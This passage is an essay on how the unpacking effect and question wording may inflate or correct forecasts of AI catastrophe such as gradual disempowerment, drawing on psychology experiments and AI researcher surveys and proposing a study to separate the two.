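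Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, or follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His critique should still lower an estimate made without considering resistance, though perhaps by less than it first seems. Suppose a forecaster gave the residual case a probability of 0.10, assuming nobody would fight back, and now expects serious resistance in half of those futures. If resistance succeeds in half of the futures where it occurs, 0.025 moves to "no catastrophe". If in another quarter of them a government crushes the revolt and a few people then rule by force, 0.0125 moves to power concentration. The residual case falls to 0.0625, but the total probability of catastrophe falls by only 0.025, because some of the resistance ends in a different catastrophe.

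## Do risk estimates rise only because the scenario has been named?

A forecaster who raises their estimate of AI risk after reading about gradual disempowerment may have learned something about how companies and states work. But psychologists have found that people often judge an event more probable when someone merely spells out its parts. This unpacking effect might explain some or all of the increase. The old estimate might still have been too low, because the forecaster had neglected possibilities that nobody had spelled out.

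### The car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They asked students to think of 100 occasions when a car failed to start and to estimate how many each kind of fault had caused. One group saw a diagram with six kinds of fault and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw diagrams that left out three of the six. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the diagram probably didn't cover every possibility.

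| Cause of the failure | Full diagram (93 people) | First short diagram (29 people) | Second short diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

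People with a short diagram should have moved the share of the missing faults to "all other problems". That would have brought the category to 46.8% for the first short diagram and 61.1% for the second. They moved only about a sixth of the missing share there with the first diagram and just over a quarter with the second. The rest went to the faults still on the diagram.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did better, but still moved only about 40% of the missing share. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error of this kind but didn't avoid it.

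A forecaster who lists only AI takeover and coups is in a similar position to the people with a short diagram. Their estimate for the catch-all is probably too low, and their estimates for takeover and coups may be too high. If so, when they learn about gradual disempowerment, they should lower those two estimates as well as add a new one.

The table can't show whether the estimated total changes, since everyone had to explain the same 100 failures. But in a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a short diagram also thought the car less likely to fail, which is closer to the forecaster's problem. Neither study shows which group was right. The 46.8% comes from the answers of people who saw the full diagram, not from repair records.

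### Why the parts seem likelier than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If s stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

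s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis usually increases the support people see for it. It may remind them of possibilities they had forgotten, and it draws attention to the ones they remembered.

Suppose a forecaster's support for "catastrophe" is 1 and for "no catastrophe" is 3, so the estimated risk is 1/4, or 0.25. The forecaster then reads an article about gradual disempowerment, which describes only the ways a catastrophe could happen. If support for "catastrophe" grows by half, to 1.5, the estimate rises to 1.5/4.5, or 0.33. If the article also described the ways things could go well, and support for "no catastrophe" grew by half too, to 4.5, the estimate would return to 1.5/6, or 0.25.

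Redelmeier, Koehler, Tversky and a colleague later gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995). Half of the doctors, chosen at random, estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given a longer list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

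The short list may have made some doctors forget appendicitis. Forgetting can't explain the next result. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each of them about just one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
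| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The estimates add up to 164%, although only one of the outcomes can happen. Physicians already know that a patient might live or die, so the estimates must have been too high because each question drew attention to one outcome. The published frequencies were lower than the average estimate in all four cases.

When there were only two possibilities, the average estimates added up to almost 100%. Medical students who estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay gave an average of 78%, and others who estimated his chance of dying there gave 21%. A forecaster can therefore give consistent answers about "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and still change both after seeing a longer list of scenarios.

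When a forecaster raises their estimate of AI risk after reading an article, the increase may be a correction if the article reminded them of a possibility they had left out. It is a mistake if they had already counted that possibility and the article only made it more vivid.

### Naming can also lower an estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that spelling out typical examples had no effect on estimates and spelling out atypical ones lowered them. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", for example. The researchers suggested that the listed examples replace the ones people would otherwise think of, so someone who reads the list thinks of cirrhosis instead of, perhaps,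 cancer and heart attacks.

Gradual disempowerment is not a typical AI catastrophe to people who grew up with films about rebellious machines. If researchers asked people to estimate the risk of "gradual disempowerment or any other AI catastrophe", some might think mainly of tax revenue and company boards, find the idea far-fetched, and give a lower number than if they had been asked only about "AI catastrophe".

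Estimates also depend on how varied the listed examples are. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people. One description was of an Italian businessman who might travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Overall, people gave higher estimates when the examples were more varied, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. In the small pilot experiment, estimates for descriptions without examples fell in between. A list of several kinds of AI revolt resembles the list of eastern cities, and adding gradual disempowerment makes it more varied. That could raise the total estimate even if gradual disempowerment itself seems unlikely.

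People can also underrate every possibility they are asked about. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which people's estimates for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%. They attribute this to differences in how people gather evidence for each possibility. Someone who knows little about how institutions fail might therefore give gradual disempowerment a low number because little evidence comes to mind. The direction of the error depends on the person and on the list, so subtracting a fixed amount from every new estimate would not correct it.

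### What AI researchers answered in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers before anyone had published the term "gradual disempowerment" and before today's AI systems existed. The results are out of date as forecasts, but they still show how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers to a broad question about extinction or disempowerment through "future AI advances" and to a narrower version in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". No respondent saw more than one version.

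| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

Any catastrophe that comes from failing to control AI also comes from AI advances, so the narrower question should never get a higher estimate. Yet its median was twice as high in both years. People like round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion could move a median from 5% to 10%. But the means for 2023 also differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

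Another question worked more like the long lists in the medical study. Respondents assumed that machines would one day surpass human workers at every task, then divided 100% among long-run impacts ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 they gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, a mean of 9%, well below the 16.2% for the broad question. The assumption about machines should, if anything, have raised the estimate. Perhaps seeing good outcomes on the list led respondents to give the bad ones less probability, or perhaps some thought that people could be disempowered without the result being extremely bad.

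Because these questions combine disempowerment with extinction, we can't tell how many respondents had slow disempowerment in mind. Many were worried about parts of it. In 2023, 79% thought the use of AI to manipulate public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about AI worsening economic inequality. But someone can worry about both without including a permanent loss of human influence in their 5% risk estimate.

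Wording can have a much larger effect on people outside the field. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

### Before and after a talk

If higher estimates come from learning about an overlooked danger, people new to the subject should start with lower estimates than experts and then catch up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers a rough test of this. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin. The two surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched both sets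 of answers for 89 people.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, so newcomers weren't catching up when their estimates rose. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates. Some of the increase may therefore have come from having just heard a forceful case, and it might fade.

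The evidence is weak because the groups were small and self-selected. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the talk was about extinction rather than gradual disempowerment. The AI Impacts results point the other way. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher risk estimates, though this could be because people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

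### Correction or inflation?

In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew public attention to a remote risk of contamination. The debate became heated, and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Slovic and colleagues concluded that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Gradual disempowerment is just as hypothetical, and writers can always add detail to it.

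On the other hand, people are slow to notice harm that builds up gradually. Slovic and colleagues list this among the ways experts overlook routes to disaster. People had long recognised mining accidents as a danger of coal power, but took much longer to discover that acid rain was damaging ecosystems. The public makes a similar mistake about causes of death. People in the researchers' studies thought murder more common than death from diabetes or stomach cancer, although each disease killed more people. Those diseases kill one person at a time and seldom made the newspapers. These findings support Bostrom's suspicion that people underrate dull catastrophes.

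I think the experiments give forecasters more reason to distrust a short list of scenarios than to ignore a newly added one. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. For AI risk, that means also describing good futures in detail, such as one where people keep control through laws and institutions, or one where they lose some influence and win it back.

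Both errors can also affect the same person. A forecaster might raise their risk estimate from 0.25 to 0.35 after reading about gradual disempowerment, though they would have chosen 0.29 after seeing a balanced list of all the possibilities. Compared with 0.29, the old estimate was too low and the new one is too high.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could measure how much of an increase comes from the list and how much from the argument. They would first ask participants for the total chance of an AI catastrophe, and ask them to write down the routes to it that they had in mind. A few weeks later, they would give each participant one of four lists at random:

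| List | Catastrophes | Other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Short | AI takeover, rule by a small group, any other catastrophe | One line |
| Long | The same three, plus all humans losing power without a takeover or a small ruling group | One line |
| Decoy | The same three as the short list, but with takeover split into "by one AI system" and "by several" | One line |
| Balanced | The same four as the long list | Four lines, each describing a different way to avoid catastrophe |

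Participants would divide 100 possible futures among the lines. The 100 have to include futures without a catastrophe, because otherwise the overall risk couldn't change. Asking for numbers of futures rather than probabilities should also help, because Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates exceed the proper total by less when they judge frequencies.

Every group would need the same definition of catastrophe, and the researchers should ask separately how many of the futures end in extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument for extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world couldn't survive or adapt. An argument for permanent disempowerment doesn't have to explain this, so someone could reasonably assign it a much higher probability.

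If the long list gave the same total as the short one, and the new line took its share from "any other catastrophe", the participants had already counted the scenario. If the total rose, the decoy would help explain why. It has as many lines as the long list but no new kind of catastrophe, so any rise from the short list to the decoy would come from the extra line alone. Suppose the average total was 25 on the short list, 28 on the decoy and 33 on the long list. About three of the eight extra points would then come from splitting a category, and the other five would need another explanation.

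The routes that people wrote down at the start would help explain those five points. Participants who had already described a slow loss of power wouldn't have needed a reminder, so if their totals rose as much as everyone else's, the list probably just drew attention to the scenario. If the increase came almost entirely from people who hadn't mentioned the scenario, the better explanation would be that the list reminded them of it. The balanced list would then show how much of the increase remains when good futures get equal space.

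To test the argument itself, the researchers could add a fifth group that reads Kulveit and colleagues' reasons before filling in the long list. The original long-list group would read an equally vivid description of the outcome, without any reasons to expect it. If both groups gave the same total, the reasons would have made no difference.

The experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if answers varied as much as they did in the 2023 survey. Five groups would need about 1,650 people in total, fewer than the 2,778 AI researchers who took part in 2023. Asking everyone again a few months later would show whether any increase lasts.

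Even a lasting increase could be wrong. The researchers could test which kind of list makes people more accurate by using the same design for questions with known answers, such as how past democracies collapsed or why large companies failed. If people given short lists consistently underestimated slow decline, and longer lists brought them closer to the record, forecasters would have good reason to trust the higher estimate for AI. They would still have to judge how closely those cases resemble a society that no longer needs human work.
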